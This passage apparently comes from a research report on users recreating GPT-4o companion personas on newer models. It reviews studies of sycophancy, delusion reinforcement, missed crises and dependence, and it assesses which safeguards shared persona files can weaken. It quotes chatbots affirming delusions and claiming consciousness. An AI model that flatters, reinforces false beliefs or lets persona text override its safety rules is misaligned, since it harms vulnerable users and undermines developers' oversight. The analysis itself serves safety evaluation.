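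Automatic notes can also drift. If the model has begun to sound slightly wrong, the next set of notes may record the changed style as part of the character. Users can guard against this by keeping an unedited copy of the original description. One of the Toronto interviewees kept a statement that her companion had written about himself, in case she needed to "remind him".

### Why the verdicts are hard to trust

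Almost everyone who judges a copy knows which model is answering. One user quoted by Lin no longer wanted to chat by the third exchange with GPT-5. When GPT-4o briefly came back, this person cried, laughed and compared the two models' replies, and found that GPT-5's "couldn't touch me in any capacity". The difference may have been real, but grief and relief would have made even a small difference feel large.

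Users' expectations can also make a copy seem closer to the original than it is. The blogger who moved Caelum worked on it from September to Christmas Day 2025 and nearly gave up several times. After that much effort, a person has strong reasons to hear the old voice. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) suggests that even the weaker imitations in its tests could mislead lay readers who don't look closely at style. A user may therefore accept a copy that a classifier would easily distinguish from the original.

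Users can be satisfied with a copy that doesn't closely match the original. One respondent in the Toronto survey preferred a companion on GPT-5 because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", even though that made it a poor match with GPT-4o.

Forums show only the verdicts that people choose to post. If 300 of 1,000 users are happy with their copies, and 20% of the happy users post about it compared with 5% of the disappointed ones, readers will see 60 successes and 35 failures. Nearly two-thirds of the posts would be favourable, although 70% of the users were disappointed. In a week of protest, posts could easily overrepresent the disappointed users instead.

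The copies also have no single original to match, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o's manner several times and later routed some messages in its conversations to other models. Two users who both miss GPT-4o may be judging their copies against different behaviour.

The users also changed. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and moved to personal matters so gradually that many did not notice. Such users often remember the original as it was after months of increasingly intimate conversation, and they judge a copy in its first week against that memory.

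### A blind comparison

An experiment could remove most of these biases by hiding which model wrote each reply. The participants would be former GPT-4o users who still have their chats and persona files. Each would write some new messages like those they used to send, and the researchers would collect four replies to every message.

| Source of the reply | Purpose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the user's files | Serves as the original |
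| GPT-4o again, with the same files | Shows how much the original varies |
| The new model with the same files | Is the copy under test |
| The new model without the files | Checks that participants can notice a difference |

The participant would see two replies at a time, one from GPT-4o and the other from either the copy or the new model without files, and choose the one that sounded more like the old companion. The replies would be unnamed and in random order. If the copy were perfect, people would pick the original 50% of the time, which is chance. If they picked it 60% of the time against the copy and 90% against the new model without files, the files would have closed three-quarters of the gap. If they picked it 50% of the time against both, they probably could not recognise GPT-4o from single replies at all, and the result would not show that the files had worked.

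About 200 choices are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy fairly reliably from the 50% expected from guessing, but rather more are needed if each person makes many of them. One user judging ten pairs would learn little, because guessing gives seven or more correct answers 17% of the time.

The researchers would ask separately which reply the participant preferred, since people might recognise the original and still prefer the copy. They would repeat the choices after 50 and 100 exchanges to measure drift. To test recall, they would ask about real events and some that never happened. A classifier could score the wording, and strangers who did not know the source could rate how often each version teased, agreed or objected.

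The hardest part of comparing a copy with the original is obtaining the original. The GPT-4o snapshots that developers can still use predate the changes that many users remember, and they will be available only until January 2027. Saved chats contain replies from the right version, but participants may recognise replies they have read before, and some of the later replies may have come from other models. The best design would use both sources and check whether the results agree.

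## Whether the removed risks return

A blind comparison can show whether a copy sounds like the original, but not whether it is safe to talk to. Most people who miss GPT-4o ask for its warmth and familiarity. The model's critics associate those qualities with sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, emotional dependence and missed signs of crisis. A recreated persona could bring back all, some or none of these risks.

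Most safety tests use a model's default settings. Fewer studies, nearly all from 2026, add persona instructions, a user profile or stored memories, which is closer to what happens when someone loads a persona file.

### How the newer models behave by default

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, thousands of users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim on GPT-4o, the intermediate model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about AI companionship, each with ten user messages. Each model went through every scenario five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. An automated scorer rated each reply from 1 to 10 on several measures.

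| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

The newest model was better at detecting danger but more likely to give advice it should have left to someone else. Advice safety means avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical questions to professionals. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64, so the old behaviour was not worse in every respect.

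Scores usually recovered as the scenarios ended, which raised the averages and masked some serious failures. In a scenario featuring a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In another scenario, where a lonely retiree becomes dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

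Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a loss because GPT-4o was less predictable and people remember its best moments. The scores give this only weak support. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, against 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini's varied more than either and few people mourned it. The researchers reply that ordinary ChatGPT users rarely talked to o4-mini. Users may instead have been describing something the empathy score doesn't measure, such as playfulness or pet names. All three models also scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear.

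The study has other limits. It used one short system prompt, which asked for a warm and supportive assistant, with no persona file or memory. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated person never reacted to what the chatbot said. The study tested GPT-5-mini instead of the larger models that many GPT-4o subscribers moved to. The scorer, EmpathyC, is made by the company Michael Keeman founded, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The results are reasonable evidence that default crisis handling improved, but they do not show what happens after a user changes the instructions.

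*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its research assistants recorded how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded to delusional users, both in ChatGPT and through the API. One noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the person to "stay with me". Another wrote that GPT-5 "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses". But one GPT-5 reply redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, apparently by borrowing the user's vocabulary. A persona file could have a similar effect, because it also gives the model a lot of vocabulary to borrow.

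### Whether warmth brings sycophancy with it

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested warmth separately from any particular persona. They rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

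The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 when the message also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

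To check whether retraining alone had caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with blunt, neutral replies. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Nearly all of them also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

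Forum users can't retrain GPT-5.2, but they can ask it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this approach by putting warmth instructions in the system prompts of three original models. The effect was weaker than with training and varied between models and tasks. At worst, when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. The researchers note that more examples in the prompt might change the result. That possibility matters for persona files like Rob's, which can include thousands of words of old replies.

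Later work suggests that part of the problem comes from how people define warmth. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained a small Llama model with another AI model grading its replies. They asked Claude to write grading rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured not correcting users even when they were factually wrong.

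Training that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% when the training favoured the opposite values. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at about six percentage points. The researchers had chosen values they expected to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, emphasising some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it. Training a model to value support therefore does not always make it sycophantic, but it is easy to define support in a way that does.

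Persona files contain the same ambiguity. The instruction "use pet names" concerns only style, but "always be on my side" can mean staying kind during a disagreement or never disagreeing. The gardening file described earlier avoids this because it includes an instruction to say when a plan will not work.

#### A direct test of persona instructions

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models short persona descriptions and asked them to respond to 20 false claims that the user stated confidently.

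| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed | Amazon Nova Lite agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Sceptical | 15% | 5% |

Claude's rate changed only with an anxious persona, when it rose to 20%. Nova Lite's rose with every persona except the sceptical one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that persona instructions do not push a strongly trained model below a minimum standard of behaviour. They were surprised that the bold, enthusiastic extraverted persona did more damage than the agreeable one.

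However, the test used only 20 claims, so the difference between 30% and 50% is four replies and could easily be due to chance. Claude's 15% is three replies out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The personas were also only two or three sentences long, much shorter than most companion files.

Across the study's five kinds of task, a persona's effect on one model did not predict its effect on the other. A shared description that seems harmless on Claude may therefore be less safe on another service, and forum members who copy it there would have to test it again.

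### What stored memory adds

Much of a companion's familiarity comes from what it knows about the user, and users often give a new model that history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test how such information affects a model. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each.

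The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, such as whether someone was wrong not to react more enthusiastically. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person was in the wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

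Each model answered without any context, then with a student's conversations, and then with a memory profile that summarised those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
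| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the personal details. Persona files usually contain similar instructions.

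Sycophancy sometimes increased even without personal information. Adding unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. More text in the context seems enough to make some models more agreeable.

GPT 5.1 is the most relevant model for people who used GPT-4o, and it is encouraging that its sycophancy did not change significantly. But it was already sycophantic in 41% of replies without any context, and two weeks of student questions are a weak substitute for a year of intimate conversation. Jain and colleagues also built the profiles themselves, because developers cannot use ChatGPT's own memory through the API.

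The study also found a subtler kind of sycophancy. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when a model had a very accurate picture of the student's politics. A companion with a detailed record of its user could slant its explanations in the same way without openly agreeing with the user.

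#### Why the estimates differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found much smaller effects. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each containing a claim that a model should question or qualify, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so it mattered that the profile matched the user.

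The two studies used different questions and definitions, so their figures of seven and 45 points estimate different things, but both studies suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

The total increase also depended on the profile's position, falling to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when about 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message. Long conversations also weaken a persona, so the old voice and the extra agreement may fade together. If so, a user who pastes the description back in to restore the voice may also restore the extra agreement.

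#### GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with the same memories

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-4o more directly with one of its successors. In each of 200 tests, they put between 4 and 16 notes about a user into the system prompt, then asked a question that called for an objective answer. A model failed if at least one of three replies deferred to the user's stored beliefs. GPT-4o failed 88% of the tests and GPT-5.2 failed 59%, the lowest rate among 18 models, for which the median was about 98%.

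Those numbers overstate how often a single reply goes wrong, because a model had three chances to fail each test. A failure rate of 59% could come from as few as 26% of individual replies failing, and 88% from as few as 51%. The researchers had also searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the rates do not describe everyday use. GPT-5.2 ran with a high level of reasoning, which people do not always get in ChatGPT. Still, the newer model did better on the same notes and questions, so at least some of the improvement seems to remain when memory is added.

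Removing memories reduced sycophancy failures but also made the replies less personal. Pulipaka and colleagues tried supplying only memories that closely matched the question. Under the strictest filter, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, while the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. For someone trying to restore a companion, that would be close to losing its memory.

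Summarising conversations may make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher than when the models had the original conversation in context, probably because the systems saved the user's mistaken belief but dropped the correction.

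A companion's journal can also carry risks over to the next model. Suppose a user says they feel better without their medication, and the old chatbot urges them to call their doctor. If the day's summary says only "feels better without the medication", the next model receives the user's belief without the warning. Users can reduce this risk by recording disagreements as well as shared views.

A companion chatbot may feel familiar without flattering the user. In MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain argues that there are many ways to personalise a model without making it overly agreeable. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus also showed little extra sycophancy in tests that added information about the user. But a persona file with instructions to be warm and loyal and a summary of the user's beliefs combines several conditions that have increased agreement in other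 models.

### Harms that build over a conversation

Researchers can detect sycophancy in a single reply, whereas delusions and dependence usually develop over many. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user pressed Qwen, an open model, about whether it was conscious. Qwen began cautiously but moved away from its default character as the user kept objecting. When the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

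Qwen reached that point through conversation alone, without a persona file. A file that already describes the chatbot as a conscious being who loves the user might bring a model to a similar point much sooner.

Affection and delusion can also be hard to separate. In one example from *DelusionEval* (2026), a user tells Grok 4 that a remembered event never happened, and wonders whether it was a "vestibule vision" implanted to produce feelings they had asked for. Grok calls the user "beloved", says they are right and elaborates on this fantastical explanation instead of questioning it. Recreated companions sometimes invent shared memories, so their users could face a similar situation.

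However, affirmation is often appropriate. One of the behaviours *DelusionEval* counts is positive affirmation, and the paper's example is GPT-5.4 Nano's reply to someone who had been sober for 30 days. A test that treated all encouragement as harmful would penalise warmth that people reasonably want.

Much less is known about missed crises. Keeman and Keeman tested default behaviour, and the memory studies tested advice, opinions and facts, not emergencies. Instructions such as "never lecture me" or "stay in character" could make a model slower to mention a crisis line. But developers can give safety rules more authority than a user's instructions and route sensitive messages to another model. A good score for default crisis detection therefore doesn't show how well a model would detect crises when using a persona file.

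*CompanionSafe* (2026) has a design better suited to this question. One model plays a companion character, and another plays a user with a particular background and psychological state who keeps pressing when the companion deflects, reassures or tries to calm things down. Researchers could replace the companion character with a persona from a shared file and compare its replies with the default assistant's.

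Dependence is even harder to test because it concerns what a person does over weeks or months. Keeman and Keeman's boundary score measures only whether replies kept a suitable distance, and it barely differed between models. In one scenario, a user tried to guilt-trip the chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice. Although many people became attached to GPT-4o, it had a perfect boundary score for its first six replies, while the two newer models fell to 8.

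For companion users, the file may therefore pose more risk than the model. Someone who writes "you are my husband and you miss me when I'm gone" is asking for closeness that the default GPT-4o did not always offer. To find out whether this increases dependence, researchers would have to follow people with restored companions and similar people without them, and track their sleep, friendships and how they cope when the service is unavailable.

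### Measuring how much of an improvement survives

None of these studies tested the persona files that forum members actually share, so they cannot show how much of the reduction in harm those files undo. A simple measure, durability, would show this. It is the share of the original reduction that survives the best shared instructions:

durability = (old rate − new rate with instructions) / (old rate − new default rate)

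Suppose an old model gives a harmful reply in 40% of test conversations. The new model does so in 10% by default, but in 25% with the most effective instructions from a forum. The developer reduced the rate by 30 percentage points, and 15 points of that reduction remain when the instructions are used, so durability is one half.

Two other new models might have the same default rate but respond differently to the instructions.

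| New model | Default rate | Rate with instructions | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0% |

A test without the instructions would show the same fall, from 40% to 10%, for all three, so its results don't distinguish a lasting improvement from one that a single pasted paragraph can undo. Durability is negative if the new model with instructions is worse than the old one.

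An average over all users would hardly show the increase. If 1% of people used the instructions with model B, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise only from 10% to 10.15%. The developer might not notice, although the rate for that 1% would rise from 10% to 25%.

Zhang and colleagues propose a related measure, the gap between a model's highest and lowest sycophancy rates under different personas. It is useful for comparing models, but it counts improvements as instability. Of Nova Lite's 45-point gap, 25 points came from the sceptical persona, which made the model safer. The gap also leaves out the older model, so it cannot show how much of a developer's improvement has survived.

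#### Finding the best instructions fairly

Choosing the "best" file creates a statistical problem. Imagine that researchers try 100 shared files on the new model, with 20 test conversations each, and that none of the files has any effect, so the true rate of harmful replies is 10% for all of them. By chance, the file with the most harmful replies will typically produce about six out of 20, or 30%. The researchers would then calculate a durability of about 33% instead of the true 100%.

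Researchers testing whether a shared instruction file brings back the removed risks can avoid overstating its effect by using one set of conversations to choose the file and a fresh set to measure it. They also need to report how extensively they searched for the file, since a forum with thousands of members may find a more effective one than a small team would.

Researchers must also choose which of the old model's rates to use. The formula above is meant to use its default rate, to measure how much of the developer's change survives. But some users had already given GPT-4o detailed instructions. If its harmful replies rose to 60% with their files, a new model that reached 25% with the same files would still be much safer for them. Researchers who can run the old model should report its rate both by default and with the users' files.

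The results so far are consistent with very different answers. If a persona file added seven percentage points to the default rate of 10%, as user profiles did on average in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, about three-quarters of the reduction would remain. If it added 45 points, as memory profiles did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new model would be more harmful than the old one. Those studies measured different behaviours from the one in the invented example, so neither figure is a forecast for GPT-4o's successors.

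Each risk needs its own figure, because a file might bring back most of the sycophancy but barely affect crisis detection. Researchers could calculate these figures from the same files used in the blind comparison. A file that closed most of the gap in voice and kept 90% of the safety improvement would show that people can have much of the old warmth without most of the old harm. If every file that sounded right also lost most of the safety improvement, the warmth and the harm would be much harder to separate.

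## Which safeguards hold against shared instructions

A shared persona file is text, so it can affect only the parts of a service that respond to text in the conversation. A user can change the default tone just by asking for another one. A program that runs outside the conversation and checks its messages is harder to influence. No wording can bring back a model that the company has switched off. The table begins with the safeguards that a user's text can change most easily.

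| Safeguard | What a user's text can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default tone | All of it | Very little |
| Trained preferences | Some of them, depending on the model | Training may also discourage harmless warmth |
| Rules that users may not override | Nothing, if the model obeys them | Adults who understand the risks cannot opt out |
| Routing to another model | The messages that trigger it, and perhaps the second model's manner | It interrupts harmless emotional conversations |
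| Separate checks on messages | Only the messages under examination | They block some harmless messages |
| Age and account limits | Very little | The service treats some adults as minors |
| Retirement of the model | Nothing on that service | Everyone loses the model |

### Tone and the settings for changing it

OpenAI's release notes record five changes to the default style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026. In January the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, then made it more measured 19 days later. In March it reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Changes like these take little effort and reach everyone who keeps the default settings. They hardly restrict people who write custom instructions, although a persona file that suits one default may produce the wrong tone with the next.

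OpenAI also invites users to change ChatGPT's tone. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates the controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to 19 December 2025. About a month earlier, OpenAI had added the Professional, Candid and Quirky base styles with GPT-5.1. Each control can be set to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. With seven base styles, including the default, and these four controls, a user can choose from 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations without writing any instructions.

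In one of OpenAI's examples of warmth, a user asks ChatGPT for job interview tips. With warmth set to More, it begins "You've got this" and suggests preparing a few strong stories, while the Less setting gives similar advice in a neutral tone. OpenAI describes the Friendly base style as warm and chatty. In an example of that style, a user who has waited an hour for a reply to a message asks whether they are overthinking it. ChatGPT answers "Probably" and then reassures them, so the reply is kind without being flattering.

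None of these menus controls how readily ChatGPT agrees with the user. OpenAI says that changing the base style does not change the safety rules, but its help pages give no test results to support this. Since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm instructions could make some models less accurate, it would be worth testing whether setting warmth to More also makes ChatGPT agree more readily.

OpenAI therefore permits some recreation by design. A person who chooses Friendly, turns up the warmth and emojis, and gets something like GPT-4o's voice has used ChatGPT as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, teaches the forums' basic technique of describing a personality in the instructions. A safeguard has failed only if the harmful behaviour also returns, which the durability measure would show.

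Other text can weaken these settings. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious, professional answers, may override a base style. A user who has forgotten such a memory could therefore find that a restored persona sounds flat, and might blame the new model.

### Preferences learned in training

Trained preferences are harder to change because they affect how the model responds to the instructions. In the mixture model, a persona file has to supply enough evidence to outweigh these preferences. The experiments with personas and memories suggest that the preferences hold only partly, and better in some models than in others.

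Training can also discourage replies that nobody wanted to prevent. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said it was still working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". In March it reported fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant. Some instructions shared on forums ask for the same changes, so a user who tells ChatGPT to stop lecturing may be correcting a fault that OpenAI also recognises.

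A model's preferences can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT's paying users received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version under the same name. Results from testing a shared instruction file on one version may not apply to the other.

### Rules that users may not override

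The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sorts the model's rules by who may change them. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its release notes list no change to the order of authority. The lines below are invented but typical of the requests a persona file might contain.

| Line in a persona file | Rule it affects | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tease me and use pet names. | A guideline on style | Change it, even by implication |
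| Praise every poem I write. | A default against sycophancy | Change it with an explicit request |
| Tell me I need nobody but you. | A root rule on real-world ties | Nothing |

It is unclear whether the line about poems would work in custom instructions. The Model Spec lets users explicitly override user-level defaults, which rank just above guidelines. But it also says that in ChatGPT, customisation and personalisation will never override any principle above the guideline level. That limit may apply only to OpenAI's own settings, such as Friendly, leaving users free to make the request themselves. If it also covers custom instructions, the line might work when the user types it in a chat but not when they save it in the settings.

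The document is firmer about root rules, which even OpenAI's system messages cannot override. Before September 2025, root rules and system messages had the same authority. The document also tells the model not to let lower-ranked text, including its earlier replies, influence how it interprets higher-ranked rules. A newer model therefore should not treat a pasted archive in which GPT-4o encouraged dependence as permission to do the same.

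The October 2025 update also extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing unfounded beliefs. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes matter for companion users because a persona file may present an invented event as part of a shared past.

A root rule makes no exception for an adult who understands the risk and wants the behaviour anyway. OpenAI says it prefers to make as many rules as possible into guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic. That gives people a lot of freedom over style, but it also means they can easily override most of what the document says about personality.

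The Model Spec states how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it isn't evidence that they comply. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example of a model falling short. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the compliance tests OpenAI has since built. Running such tests with popular persona files loaded would show whether the root rules hold against shared instructions.

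The rules are also looser outside ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages API customers to follow its promise about personalisation but does not require them to. A companion app built on an OpenAI model may therefore customise its behaviour more deeply than ChatGPT does, though the root rules still apply.

### Routing sensitive conversations

Routing changes which model answers. OpenAI announced its real-time router on 2 September 2025, according to Wu, and said it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected".

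OpenAI and its staff described the trigger somewhat differently. The company gave the example of a conversation that showed signs of acute distress. On 27 September, Nick Turley spoke more broadly of "sensitive and emotional topics", and said ChatGPT might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or GPT-5. The difference matters a lot to someone with an AI companion, because conversations involving grief, affection or arguments are all emotional, but only some involve danger.

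On 3 October, OpenAI changed the router to send the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when a user had chosen the automatic setting or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. With advice from mental health experts, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, calm conversations down and suggest crisis services where appropriate. The company reported that the model now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, its reasoning model, and said the change would bring helpful replies sooner. Its announcement included no scores and no figures for how often the router switched models or did so by mistake.

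#### What user text can affect

The router has to respond to what users write, so their text can trigger it. But a request for the companion to stay in character probably has little influence on a router that only sorts messages, because the request is addressed to the model.

The second model is more exposed because, to continue the conversation, it presumably receives much of the same text, which may include the persona's instructions and earlier replies. How well routing protects the user then depends on how well the second model resists that text. Routing protected users most while GPT-4o was available, because the router could replace an older model with one trained to handle distress. Now that users can only choose newer models, the switch may make less difference.

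#### False alarms

Few conversations involve acute distress, so even an accurate router could make many mistaken switches. If distress appeared in one conversation in 1,000, and the router caught 90% of those cases but also switched 1% of the other conversations, it would make 90 correct switches and 999 mistaken ones in 100,000 conversations.

Mistakes would be more noticeable in long chats. If the router judged each message separately and had a 1% chance of error each time, a harmless conversation of 100 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one mistaken switch. Companion users, who have long and emotional conversations, would see many more interruptions than people who ask for recipes. A developer might still accept this, since failing to detect a suicidal user is far worse than changing a companion's tone for one reply.

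#### What users objected to

Users complained mainly that ChatGPT did not tell them about the switch. They had selected GPT-4o and noticed from the replies that another model was answering. 量子位 reports that they started a petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o. Turley explained publicly that the switching was a safety measure, and it continued. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, which helps only those who already suspect a change.

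Another petition, in February 2026, challenged one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o, which was that only 0.1% of users chose it each day. The petition called this figure misleading because ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months, and they had to switch back by hand. The objection is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the switching lowered the figure.

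#### Its present form

OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the router can no longer work exactly as the company described it in October 2025. The release notes up to August 2026 contain no later entry on routing conversations that show distress and no mention of a replacement model. OpenAI may have continued the practice with a newer model, or it may rely more on the default models' own training.

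ChatGPT also switches models for reasons unrelated to safety. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. If a companion suddenly sounds different, the user may therefore have reached a limit rather than triggered a safety measure.

### Checks from outside the conversation

A company can also run a separate program that checks the user's message, the model's draft reply, or both. If it finds prohibited content, the service can withhold the reply or end the conversation. OpenAI offers developers a model for this, omni-moderation, which its *Deprecations* lists as the replacement for an older text-only version. Instructions to be affectionate or loyal have little effect on such a program because it doesn't play a character.

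An incident in June 2025 shows that automated monitoring can detect problems after a release. OpenAI updated o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, to improve the length of its replies, but withdrew the update less than a week later because its monitoring tools found an increase in content flags. No single user could have seen this change, since it appeared across many conversations. OpenAI did not say how many of the flagged replies were harmful.

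Separate checks on a chatbot's replies are likely to work better against clearly prohibited content than against sycophancy. "You're right, trust your instincts" is harmless to someone choosing a paint colour but dangerous to someone about to stop taking their medication. A program that looks at only one reply cannot tell these cases apart. It would need to examine more of the conversation, which takes more computing and means scanning more private material.

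### Age and account limits

The Model Spec allows OpenAI to vary its system-level rules by the user's age, and those rules outrank anything in a persona file. By January 2026, the company had introduced age prediction in most markets to identify users under 18.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play and encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a serious risk. The August 2026 update added guidance on which kinds of relationship with a chatbot are appropriate for teenagers. A companion persona that is acceptable for an adult may therefore be unavailable to a 15-year-old who pastes in the same text.

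Age prediction will misclassify some adults and some teenagers. If 10% of users were teenagers, and the system identified 90% of them but mistook 5% of adults for teenagers, a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. The teenagers it missed would get the adult rules. OpenAI has said it is working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults, with more freedom within safeguards, so these errors may matter more in future.

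A company can also restrict an account. In November 2026, Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* recorded that OpenAI had added warnings and temporary pauses in ChatGPT access as part of its measures against child sexual abuse. A pause stops the user from using the service, however they word their messages. But it would be a disproportionate response to a warm persona, which OpenAI's rules allow. It also affects only one account, so other people can still use the shared text.

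### The end of custom GPTs

A custom GPT was one of the easiest ways to share a persona, because its creator could put the instructions and files in one place and send people a link. OpenAI is now closing this channel, on different dates for different users.

OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says the retirement covers all ChatGPT plans but gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date only for affected Enterprise workspaces. Workspaces with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027, as do FedRAMP workspaces, which meet US government security requirements.

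| Account | Can people create new GPTs? | What happens to existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go, Plus and Pro | No | Still usable, with the retirement date to come in a notice |
| Affected Enterprise workspaces | Not since 26 October 2026 | They retire on 11 December 2026, or 11 February 2027 with a deferral |
| FedRAMP workspaces | Yes | They retire on 11 February 2027 |
| Business and Edu | Depends on the workspace | Workspaces receive their own notices |

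Plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps, will replace custom GPTs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* direct people to a tool called Plugin Creator to make new plugins. OpenAI presents the replacement as a product change and does not describe it as a safety measure. Since a plugin can hold instructions and files, it could presumably hold a persona too.

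Closing one channel mostly affects people who will not look for another. If 1,000 people used a persona through a shared GPT, and only 300 would copy its text into their own settings, closing the GPT would stop the other 700. It would do little to stop the most determined users, who may also be the most attached to the persona.

Moving a persona from a custom GPT to custom instructions could increase the risk to users. Custom GPTs do not use saved memories, custom instructions or previous conversations, but someone who copies the persona into their custom instructions can combine it with the information ChatGPT has stored about them. Several of the experiments with user profiles found that adding such information made models more sycophantic.

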